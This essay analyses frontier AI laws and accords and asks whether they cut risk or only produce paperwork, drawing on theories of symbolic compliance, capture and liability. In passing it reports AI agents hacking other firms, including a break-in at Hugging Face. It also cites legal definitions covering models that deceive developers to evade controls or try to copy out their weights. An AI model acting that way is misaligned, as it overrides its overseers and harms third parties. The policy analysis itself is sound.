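# Whether regulation of frontier AI can be more than performative: what laws and standards can and cannot control

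## What performative regulation is, and what frontier AI laws now require

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems companies build on them. Only a few companies train such models, and the best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. For years their safety practices rested mostly on their own promises. That changed in 2025 and 2026, when California, New York and Illinois each passed a law on catastrophic risk from frontier AI and the European Union's AI Act began to apply to the makers of large general-purpose models. Lawmakers were concerned about much the same dangers in each case: expert help with biological or chemical weapons, serious cyberattacks, and models that escape their developers' control.

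Many people who work on AI safety, including some who work on AI policy, doubt that these rules make anyone safer. They ask whether any version of AI regulation could be more than performative. Performative regulation means rules that show concern and produce evidence of compliance without lowering the risk they target. This complaint differs from saying that a rule is too strict or too lenient, because even a rule that is expensive to obey can leave the danger unchanged.

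### Four ways to regulate a danger

Restaurant food safety illustrates the kinds of regulation a government can choose from. A process rule requires a procedure rather than a result, such as having cooks record the fridge temperature twice a day. An outcome rule forbids a result, such as the sale of chicken that carries salmonella, and leaves the kitchen to decide how to avoid it. An input control acts further up the supply chain, for example by letting restaurants buy shellfish only from licensed beds. In AI, input controls mostly concern chips and data centres. Under liability, the state prescribes nothing in advance but lets a diner who falls ill sue, and the prospect of paying for the harm is supposed to make the cook careful.

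A cook might fill in the week's fridge temperatures from memory on Friday afternoon. The log would be complete and the inspector satisfied, even if the fridge had been broken since Tuesday. Or the owner might appoint a food-safety officer and put a manual on the shelf while everyone cooks as before. Both are examples of symbolic compliance, which means adopting the policies, offices and documents that a law asks for without changing the work itself. It is the main way a sensible-looking rule becomes performative.

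Process rules are the most exposed to this, because the inspector checks the paperwork rather than the food that makes people ill. They can still help, since a cook who really does read the thermometer twice a day will notice a broken fridge. Outcome rules are difficult in a different way, because somebody has to measure the outcome. A laboratory can swab a chicken, but there is no agreed test for the chance that an AI model will help someone build a weapon, and a regulator cannot reasonably wait for that to happen. This is probably a large part of why legislators have so often chosen process rules for AI.

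### When a rule lowers risk

A rule lowers the risk it names only if all of the following hold:

1. It covers the right actors, meaning those whose work creates the danger.
2. The regulator can see what they do.
3. Compliance requires a change in conduct.
4. That change lowers the risk.
5. A breach costs more than it gains.

Failing on one count is enough to make a rule ineffective. The rule behind the Friday-afternoon log applies to the right kitchen and might carry a heavy fine, but the health department sees only the log, so it never imposes the fine.

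The requirement that a rule change conduct is hard to apply, because it means comparing what a company does with what it would have done without the rule, which nobody can observe directly. Legislators often write into law what the better companies already do. Such a rule changes nothing on the day it takes effect, but it may matter a year later if a company would otherwise have dropped the practice to keep up with a competitor. Penalties also have to be discounted by the chance that they will be enforced. A company with a one-in-ten chance of paying a $1 million fine should count it as about $100,000, plus whatever embarrassment and legal trouble come with being caught.

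One reasonable objection to judging disclosure laws this way is that they could be worth having before they have prevented anything. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how California is implementing its law, describes an evidence dilemma in which legislators may entrench bad policy by acting early or leave people exposed by waiting. On this account, California's law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy to use. The objection seems fair, but disclosure reduces risk only if a company, customer or legislature acts on the evidence.

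### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt to regulate frontier AI was stricter than its current law. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers, among other things, to be able to shut down a covered model completely. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) reports that critics thought this "kill switch" was technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. In his veto statement, Newsom asked for an approach based on empirical analysis of what AI systems can do. A state working group then wrote a report on good regulatory practice, and in 2025 the legislature passed SB 53, a pared-down successor. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw the same shift from liability towards transparency in several states at the time.

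Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which includes the successive drafts, shows that one version would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, a requirement legislators later removed. The same version called for a safety protocol "in specific detail", while the final one asks only how the developer "approaches" a list of topics. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists further cuts, including one that limited certain kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Most of these changes made the law easier to comply with. Several also reduced what outsiders could find out, which directly affects what the regulator can see.

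### What each instrument requires

The five most important instruments are now three state laws, the EU's rules and a voluntary accord the White House announced in September 2026. In the table, "operations" are the arithmetic operations used to train a model, a quantity usually called training compute.

| Instrument | Applies from | Who it covers | Main duties | Outside check | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
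| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety framework; report with each new model; incident reports within 15 days; quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | None compulsory | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | As in California | As in California, but framework "in detail", incident reports within 72 hours, and a filed disclosure statement | None compulsory | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
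| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | As in California | Close to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours and a filed disclosure statement | Independent audit every year | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | August 2025 | Developers of models above 10^25 operations on the EU market | Assessment and management of systemic risks; a security goal; incident reports within 2 to 15 days | Outside evaluators for most new models | Enforcement by the European Commission |
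| White House Accord | September 2026 | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, a board committee | External auditor | None |

California's SB 53, reproduced in full in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), sets up two tiers of developer. Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply to this second group.

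A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, a plan for finding and managing catastrophic risks. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon or evading its developer's control. The framework must explain, among other things, which capability thresholds the company uses, what it does when a model crosses one, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risk from its internal use of a model.

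Under the statute, the company decides where the thresholds should lie and how much risk is too much. The law is more than a publishing requirement because the company must then follow its framework or face a penalty. As a result, a company that writes a demanding framework takes on more legal exposure than one that writes a vague one. A company can also change a framework it finds inconvenient without any official's approval, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

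The legislature noted in its findings that major developers had already made such frameworks a voluntary industry practice, but that reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient. So if the law changes conduct, it should do so mainly at companies that were lagging or might otherwise have dropped the practice. A related provision, which may matter as much as the framework requirement, bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and bars large developers from misstating their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

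A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. But the definition is narrow. Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass counts even if the harm is only to property. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Large developers also send the Office summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they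 specify.

The public sees much less, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. From January 2027, the Office must issue a yearly report on incidents in anonymous, aggregated form.

Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must also publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but the penalty clause sets no fine if it doesn't.

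Employees are the other source of information. Developers may not retaliate against staff who work on catastrophic risk if they tell the authorities about a serious danger or a violation. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation organisation METR, adds that a general California law protects every employee in the state who reports a breach of SB 53. Since the state has no inspectors inside these companies, employee reports may be the most likely way for it to learn that a developer's work does not match its framework.

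The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, defends the whole design on the ground that the technology changes too fast for anything more specific, and calls mandated transparency the right starting point. This is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but less clearly one against an independent check on what companies disclose.

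**New York.** The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited the deployment of any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). This rule regulated outcomes, though vaguely. The governor negotiated an amendment with lawmakers, signed the act in December 2025, and signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the prohibition. It repeals the original article and replaces it with one that follows California's law nearly word for word.

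The remaining differences mostly favour the regulator. A company must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic in its framework. It must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services must approve any schedule other than quarterly for the company's internal-use summaries. Large developers fund that office in proportional shares, and they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement only slightly resembles a licence, because the items the statute lists for the statement are names, addresses, owners and contact people, not how dangerous the model might be. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the act gives private citizens no right to sue.

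**Illinois.** Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Its main addition is the audit that California's legislators had dropped, which Illinois will require two years earlier than their draft would have. No other US jurisdiction requires one (Dunne, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit and some other duties don't apply until January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Penalties match New York's, according to a summary from the technology vendor Carahsoft, and only Illinois's attorney general can enforce them.

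The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the text as it left its first chamber) bars the company and its auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with people who have expertise in frontier model safety. The company must give the auditor access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it may require the auditor to read them on company premises and take no notes away. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials may also request the report, and the company may redact their copy as well.

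The auditor examines compliance with the law's section on frameworks and disclosure. This means checking whether the company wrote a framework, followed it, and published what it had to, and whether its internal controls are in order. An auditor with access can detect symbolic compliance by comparing the written framework with what the company does. But a company could pass while following a framework whose thresholds are far too generous, so the audit gives the regulator a better view of the company's conduct without establishing whether that conduct lowers the risk.

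OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) quotes the company calling it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", and reports that OpenAI published a governance framework to match the three states' requirements on the day the Illinois House unanimously passed the bill. By itself, the endorsement could mean either that the laws shape what companies do or that they require little that a leading company would mind doing.

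The European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, on any company whose model is on the EU market, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. The Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can use to show they comply. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories to its safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show compliance by other adequate means and may face more requests for information. Like the state laws, the Code covers weapons, offensive cyber capability and loss of control, but it also covers harmful manipulation.

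The Code differs most from California's rules on incident reporting. Under the Code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The company must report theft of a model's weights even if no one is hurt. It must also follow up on incidents with a root cause analysis.

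The Code also goes further on testing. Signatories must bring in qualified outside evaluators for a new model unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The evaluators should have adequate time, with 20 business days as the recommended minimum, and adequate access, which may include a version of the model with most of its safeguards removed. On security, each signatory must name the kinds of attacker it will keep away from its models and adopt measures good enough to do so. The list must include at least non-state outside attackers and insiders, a category that includes a model trying to copy itself out. This security requirement is closer to an outcome rule than anything in the state laws, but many of the Code's requirements depend on the words "adequate" and "appropriate". The Code's effect therefore depends on how the Commission interprets those words, and the Commission's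 enforcement powers date only from August 2026.

**The White House Accord.** On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page statement. It came after AI agents from several companies had hacked into other firms (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). Each company agreed to run internal controls on its models, have an internal team make sure the controls work, bring in an independent external auditor, and send the reports to a committee of its board. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press, 2026), but it is not legally binding. Musk described it as "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than each company grading only its own (Hürriyet Daily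 News, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, 2026).

The accord has some of the most direct language of the five, and it is plainer than any state law. Its controls are meant to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But the accord has no penalties, and it leaves open who picks the auditors and what standard they apply. It says that codifying the steps "into laws or regulations" may make sense later. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed compulsory audits, tests before deployment, and ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but none of those proposals had become law when Tam surveyed them in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* in autumn 2026.

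## The view that rules mostly produce paperwork and liability works better

Nearly every duty in the American state laws is to write a document, such as a framework, an incident notice or a summary of internal risks. Sceptics expect AI companies to become good at writing these documents and to go on building models much as before. They would rather hold the companies responsible through the courts, or put the effort into making the rest of society harder to hurt.

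### How a law turns into paperwork

The theory behind this expectation is much older than the AI laws and comes from research on schools, hospitals and employers. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why organisations have so many offices, plans and procedures that seem to have little to do with their daily work. They thought the usual explanation, that formal structure helps people coordinate complicated tasks, was only part of the answer. Organisations also adopt a department or a procedure because laws, professions and public opinion treat it as the mark of a well-run organisation. Having it brings legitimacy, which brings money and a better chance of survival, whether or not it does any good.

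General rules often fit particular jobs badly, so an organisation that followed them to the letter might work worse. Meyer and Rowan argued that many organisations deal with this by "decoupling" the formal structure from the work. The structure stays visible to outsiders, staff settle among themselves how to get things done, and managers avoid collecting figures that would expose the gap. A hospital, for example, counts the patients it treats rather than the ones it cures. Inspections become ceremonial, because a thorough one would embarrass everybody. None of this requires fraud, and Meyer and Rowan thought that people in such organisations often work hard to make things run. By the same reasoning, an AI company could have a sincere and capable safety team with little say over what the company releases.

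Some organisations are much more prone to this than others. A carmaker can't rely on appearances for long, because customers and officials can examine its cars. A school's results are harder to judge, so schools depend more on looking like proper schools. A frontier developer is in both positions. Customers find out within days if a new model writes bad code, but nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, can readily tell whether the company has made a catastrophe less likely. The theory therefore predicts tight control over the product and more ceremonial control over catastrophic risk.

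Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, described how a law can take part of its content from the organisations it governs, which she called legal endogeneity. Her main case was the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibited discrimination at work but largely left employers to decide what compliance involved. They responded with antiharassment policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices. Personnel managers and lawyers spread these from firm to firm as good practice, until having them looked like obeying the law. When an employee sued, judges increasingly accepted these procedures as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, so employers had in effect written the standard that courts applied to them.

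Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the idea in *When organizations rule*, using a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred more to employers' procedures over time. They deferred most when the employee had little power and when the legal theory depended on features of the organisation that a judge could not observe. A related study of the law's first 35 years, *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on such procedures without examining them. The pattern was especially strong in opinions by liberal judges, so a judge's sympathy with a law's aims seems to offer little protection against it.

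These are correlations, and some judges may have cited a grievance procedure because the employee's case was already weak, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the studies show judges inferring from the existence of a procedure that there was no discrimination, and a court could reason the same way about an AI company's safety framework.

Sending in an auditor may not solve the problem, for reasons that Michael Power, a professor of accounting, explained in *The Audit Society* (1997). Checking the work itself is expensive and takes expertise that auditors often lack, so they tend to check the organisation's own system of control. In the restaurant with the broken fridge, such an auditor would confirm that a temperature policy exists, that somebody is responsible for it and that a manager signs the log each week, all of which could be true while the chicken goes off. Power also described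 what he called colonisation, in which an organisation reshapes its work to suit the audit. A safety researcher might then spend time on a test that leaves a tidy record and neglect a worrying result that doesn't fit the form.

### Why frontier AI rules look vulnerable

In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) identified three conditions that encourage symbolic compliance: an ambiguous law, no clear measure of results, and legal intermediaries between the statute and the people doing the work. Frontier AI has all three. California lets each company choose its own risk thresholds, no agreed measure of catastrophic risk exists, and law firms and compliance vendors already sell guidance on what the new statutes mean.

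In Europe, the ambiguity lies in the technical standards that support the AI Act. Kaminski (2026) calls the Act a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law built around a softer interior of standards, and warns that this threatens both the Act's substance and its legitimacy. The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough. The standards have to do that, and many of the people qualified to write them work for the companies that must comply.

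Research on AI companies gives the sceptics some limited support. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of empirical studies, concludes that symbolic compliance may already be emerging, as companies create committees, job titles and review procedures that don't necessarily influence product decisions. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) describes companies reporting a standard score because it is easy to reuse across products, even though the harm depends on where people use the product. In *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), a study inside a company preparing for the EU AI Act, developers judged some required documents to have "negligible" value beyond compliance. Most of this work concerns AI ethics and ordinary products rather than catastrophic risk, so it shows that the mechanism operates in the industry but not how far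 it has gone at the frontier.

The sceptics' best evidence about the frontier laws themselves is probably their legislative history. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks up to June 2026. It finds that the most demanding proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. New York's legislators removed compulsory outside evaluation from their bill after fierce opposition, and also dropped its whistleblower protections. After California passed SB 53, other states' bills moved quickly towards it, which CSIS describes as a possible "lock-in effect". Much the same companies and experts advised governments on both sides of the Atlantic, so it isn't surprising that the resulting texts resemble the companies' own frameworks.

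A law that copies industry practice can be only about as good as that practice. CSIS cites a SaferAI rating in which the best company scored 34 per cent for the maturity of its risk management. It also cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for stronger safety measures, and their scores depend on what they choose to count. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) also notes that it often remained unclear whether companies followed their own written frameworks.

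CSIS reads the poor ratings as a reason to replace voluntary promises with binding ones. This is compatible with the sceptics' reading, because making a weak promise binding stops a company from abandoning it but doesn't make the promise stronger. The legislative history also has a more innocent explanation than industry pressure, since a legislature that doesn't know which precautions work could sensibly start with the ones specialists already use.

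California's penalty for departing from a published framework weakens the comparison with civil rights law, but it can deter a developer only if someone outside the company learns of the departure.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the rules that should restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A company can do this by getting a rule weakened, or by supporting a strict rule that will cost its rivals more than it costs the company.

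Compliance has large fixed costs, so it weighs more heavily on smaller companies. If a compliance programme costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company with $20 billion in sales and 4 per cent at one with $500 million. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites research which found that the EU's data protection law drove about a third of available apps out of the Google Play Store. TechSpective's *Why AI Will Humble Regulators*, a commentary on the Illinois law, says that regulation can become "both a guardrail and a moat". It adds that a company which survives the audits will look safer to the market, whatever problems remain, which Meyer and Rowan would have called legitimacy.

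Critics can point to OpenAI, which lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but asked California to make the law stricter in August 2026, a month after its own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted compulsory monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and stronger security requirements. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for the article, pointed out that competitors may be less able than OpenAI to absorb the cost.

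The charge that the laws now in force keep out small competitors is fairly weak. Most duties in the three states begin at $500 million in yearly revenue. O'Keefe and Frazier note that a training run of 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million when policymakers first proposed that threshold in 2023, so nobody training on that scale is a tiny startup. The charge is stronger for companies just above the revenue line and for developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A developer cannot monitor a copy that runs on somebody else's computer, so it could be unable to meet a future duty to monitor use.

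More generally, a company can benefit from a rule and still be constrained by it. A restaurant chain might support a costly refrigeration rule because it would drive street stalls out of business, but the chain would still have to keep its own food cold. OpenAI says its new safeguards have taken substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It adopted them before any amended law required them, so the expense doesn't show that regulation works, but a law that made them compulsory would keep OpenAI from dropping them later. A company's motive for supporting a rule is therefore poor evidence of the rule's effect. It is better evidence of which rules will be missing, since companies seldom lobby for a duty that their own systems can't meet.

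### Paying for harm instead

Tort law lets someone who suffers a harm sue whoever caused it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, made the case for it in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and the title of a later paper calls liability the "indispensable core" of AI governance. A regulator who writes a safety rule has to know which precautions work. Under liability, the company has to work that out, and filing a report doesn't free it from paying for the damage it causes. If it expects to pay, it has a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of.

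How much the paperwork matters depends on the kind of liability. Under negligence, the injured person must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. The judge has to decide what reasonable care was and may take a thick safety framework as evidence of it, which brings back Edelman's problem. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful, so the paperwork affects the result much less. Weil favours treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, the category in which American courts apply strict liability to blasting with explosives. This version of the proposal avoids the paperwork problem best, but it requires more of judges and legislators, who would have to extend the category to software.

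Other sceptics think existing law already does most of what is necessary. Fraud, product liability, computer crime and consumer protection statutes still apply when a company uses AI. California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI over the break-in may show how far courts will apply them to AI.

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, provided a way to test such claims in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He identified four considerations that decide whether liability or regulation will control a risk better:

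1. **Knowledge.** Liability has the advantage when companies know more than the regulator about the risks of their activity and the cost of reducing them.
2. **Ability to pay.** Regulation has the advantage when the harm could exceed what the company owns.
3. **The chance of escaping suit.** Regulation has the advantage when victims may be unable to show who harmed them, or may never sue.
4. **Administrative cost.** Liability tends to be cheaper, because courts act only after harm occurs, while a regulator must oversee everyone all the time.

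Developers of frontier AI know far more about their models than any state office does, which supports the case for liability, although neither side knows the probability of a catastrophe with any confidence. Relying on liability would save a small amount in administrative costs, because the state laws cover only a few companies.

Developers might escape lawsuits over harm their models help cause, which is a reason to favour regulation over liability. If a group used several models and textbooks to make a pathogen, the victims would struggle to prove that one developer's model made the difference, and the developer would argue that the criminals caused the harm. If anyone can download the model, there may be no record that the group used it.

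Ability to pay is the most serious problem. Suppose a company has $10 billion in assets and runs a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is 1 per cent of $10 billion, or $100 million. Liability gives it a tenth of the right incentive. Suppose a security programme costing $200 million a year would halve the risk. It would reduce the expected harm by $500 million, well over its cost, but would reduce the company's expected loss by only $50 million, so a company that cared only about its liability would not buy it.

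The state laws begin to treat property damage as catastrophic at $1 billion, which the company in the example could pay in full. Liability could therefore work well for serious accidents of this size, but very badly for the larger ones that worry people most. Even the diluted incentive, at $100 million a year, is a hundred times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

Weil's main answer to the shortfall is to collect the money earlier through punitive damages, which are payments beyond what compensates the victim. In the example, the company would not pay for $900 million of the harm expected each year. If the same weakness in its models also caused three minor accidents in an average year, a court could add $300 million to the damages for each, and the company would face the full $1 billion. But the court would have to estimate the likelihood and cost of a disaster that had not happened,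 which is much the same judgment that regulators find difficult. The approach also fails if no minor accidents come before the disaster.

Weil also wants legislators to require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer whose own money is at stake has a reason to inspect the developer's precautions, but the policy pays only up to its limit. In a 2025 paper, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw on the record of cybersecurity to argue that liability and insurance will be inadequate for AI safety.

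Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks liability is necessary but not sufficient. His company would be a defendant, so some suspicion is reasonable, but Shavell's analysis supports the same conclusion for very large harms. Shavell expected that the best policy would often combine liability and regulation. He also thought obeying a regulation should not by itself excuse a company from liability, because companies would then have no reason to do more than the regulation required. For frontier AI, that means complying with SB 53 should not by itself protect a company in court.

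### Making society harder to hurt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rely mainly on resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, and that would leave time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a developer can prevent misuse by making the model itself safe, because the model usually lacks the context needed to recognise misuse. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is meant for an advertising campaign or a fraud. They would therefore place much of the defence with email providers and web browsers, which are better placed to catch the fraud.

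This approach has an advantage over both regulation and liability because it doesn't depend on who built the model. Better-defended hospitals and power stations are safer against a foreign developer, a thief with stolen weights or an anonymous user of a downloaded model, none of whom a California statute can easily reach. Narayanan and Kapoor also support some regulation that produces evidence, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, so they are closer to parts of SB 53 than might be expected of "sceptics".

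The difficulty is that defenders need time. They can sometimes repair software in days, but producing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. Events in 2026 have also made it look less safe to assume that adaptation can be gradual. In April, according to CSIS, Anthropic gave only a limited set of vetted organisations access to Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems. Such a restriction can give defenders time to make repairs, so resilience may depend on a developer being willing to hold a model back. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to restrict access.

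### When AI does the paperwork

AI may also make compliance much cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier, who say they generally disagree with each other about how strictly to regulate AI, call this automated compliance. They expect AI agents to run safety tests, watch for security incidents, keep up with changes in the law, train employees, file reports and correspond with regulators. Some burdens would remain. Software can't physically guard a data centre, and automation couldn't shorten the wait if a law required a company to hold a model's weights for six months before distributing them.

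If compliance becomes cheap, the objection that rules crush small companies is much weaker. O'Keefe and Frazier propose writing "automatability triggers" into statutes, so that a rule takes effect only when AI can handle compliance at an acceptable price. Their example is a ban on the unauthorised export of the weights of certain models that would help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. The ban would begin one month after the US commerce secretary found that a tool existed that could identify such models for no more than $10,000 each, with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1 per cent. They acknowledge that the dangerous capability might arrive before the tool does, in which case the law would come too late. They also see a risk that somebody could use the tool to guide the training of a model to engineer pathogens.

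The same technology makes empty paperwork easy to produce. A long, detailed safety report used to be at least weak evidence that somebody had spent weeks thinking about the danger, but an AI model can now draft one in minutes. Software can also invent the fridge temperatures that the cook used to make up on Friday afternoon, with convincing variation from day to day. If the software reads a working thermometer instead, the log becomes more reliable than the cook's own entries. Automation should therefore help most where regulators ask for test results and system logs, and least where they ask a company to describe its approach. O'Keefe and Frazier expect regulators to use AI as well, which could let a small office examine far more raw material than its staff could read.

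One of O'Keefe and Frazier's suggestions, however, would recreate the weakness that Edelman found in civil rights law. They raise the possibility that a company that properly uses approved compliance software might receive fewer inspections, or be presumed in court to have obeyed the rules. Having the software would then count as evidence of good conduct, much as having a grievance procedure did. They would deny this protection to a company that gave the software incomplete or misleading information. To enforce that condition, a regulator would need to see the information entered into the software as well as the report it produced.

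## The view that binding rules work if outsiders can verify compliance

People who think rules for developers can work usually accept much of the sceptics' diagnosis, including that a law that requires only documents will produce only documents. They would respond by checking the documents rather than giving up on rules. They expect a company to behave differently once an outsider can compare what it wrote with what it did and penalise it for a mismatch.

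### Trust but verify

*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report by writers from the Carnegie Endowment, GovAI and other organisations, explains how California's law should achieve this. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own risk practices, carry them out and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims about the risks and how well the practices work.

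So far California relies much more on trust than on verification. SB 53 gives the state incident reports and summaries of internal risk, and it protects whistleblowers, but it provides no auditors or inspectors. The Carnegie and GovAI report acknowledges that the state will need a stronger system for evaluating models and fuller information about serious incidents. Independent checkers may also be hard to find. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

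Requiring companies to publish their safety commitments makes those commitments easier to enforce. Before 2026, a company could promise to test every model for help with biological weapons, quietly skip a test to meet a launch date, and risk little beyond embarrassment. Under SB 53, a large developer has to publish its framework, follow it, and not misstate whether it has done so. If an employee shows the attorney general that a promised test never took place, the state has to compare the company's framework with its records. It doesn't have to prove that the model was dangerous or decide how much testing is enough. Courts are much better at making this comparison than at judging the risk of a catastrophe.

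American privacy law developed in a similar way. Federal law didn't require most companies to have a privacy policy, but once a company published one, the Federal Trade Commission could treat a breach of it as deception. In 2012 the Commission settled charges that Facebook had deceived its users about privacy, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. So breaking a published promise can be expensive. But lawyers learned to write privacy policies that permit nearly everything, and AI companies have the same incentive to write permissive commitments.

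### Regulating the company instead of the model

Verification helps only if outsiders check the source of the danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI laws should apply to large developers as companies, rather than to particular models or uses.

They first criticize model-based laws, which usually apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics. It almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047, the bill California's governor vetoed that year. If a law instead covered models with specific dangerous abilities, a company that discovered one in its model would become subject to the law, which would give it a reason not to look.

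Laws about how AI is used have a different problem, because they can require paperwork for ordinary activities and still do little about the worst risks. Texas considered a bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI involved in decisions about things like jobs, loans and insurance. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an employer might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Yet the bill would have done little about a model that had learned in training to deceive people, since an employer using the model would have hardly any chance of noticing.

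Some dangers come from the company as a whole rather than from any single model. A spy might steal an important algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the safety systems. A company might also have one model that is a skilled autonomous agent but knows nothing dangerous about biology, and a weaker one that has the knowledge but can't do much with it. Each could pass its own tests, and the risk would come from combining them. An inspector who examines the whole company might notice such risks.

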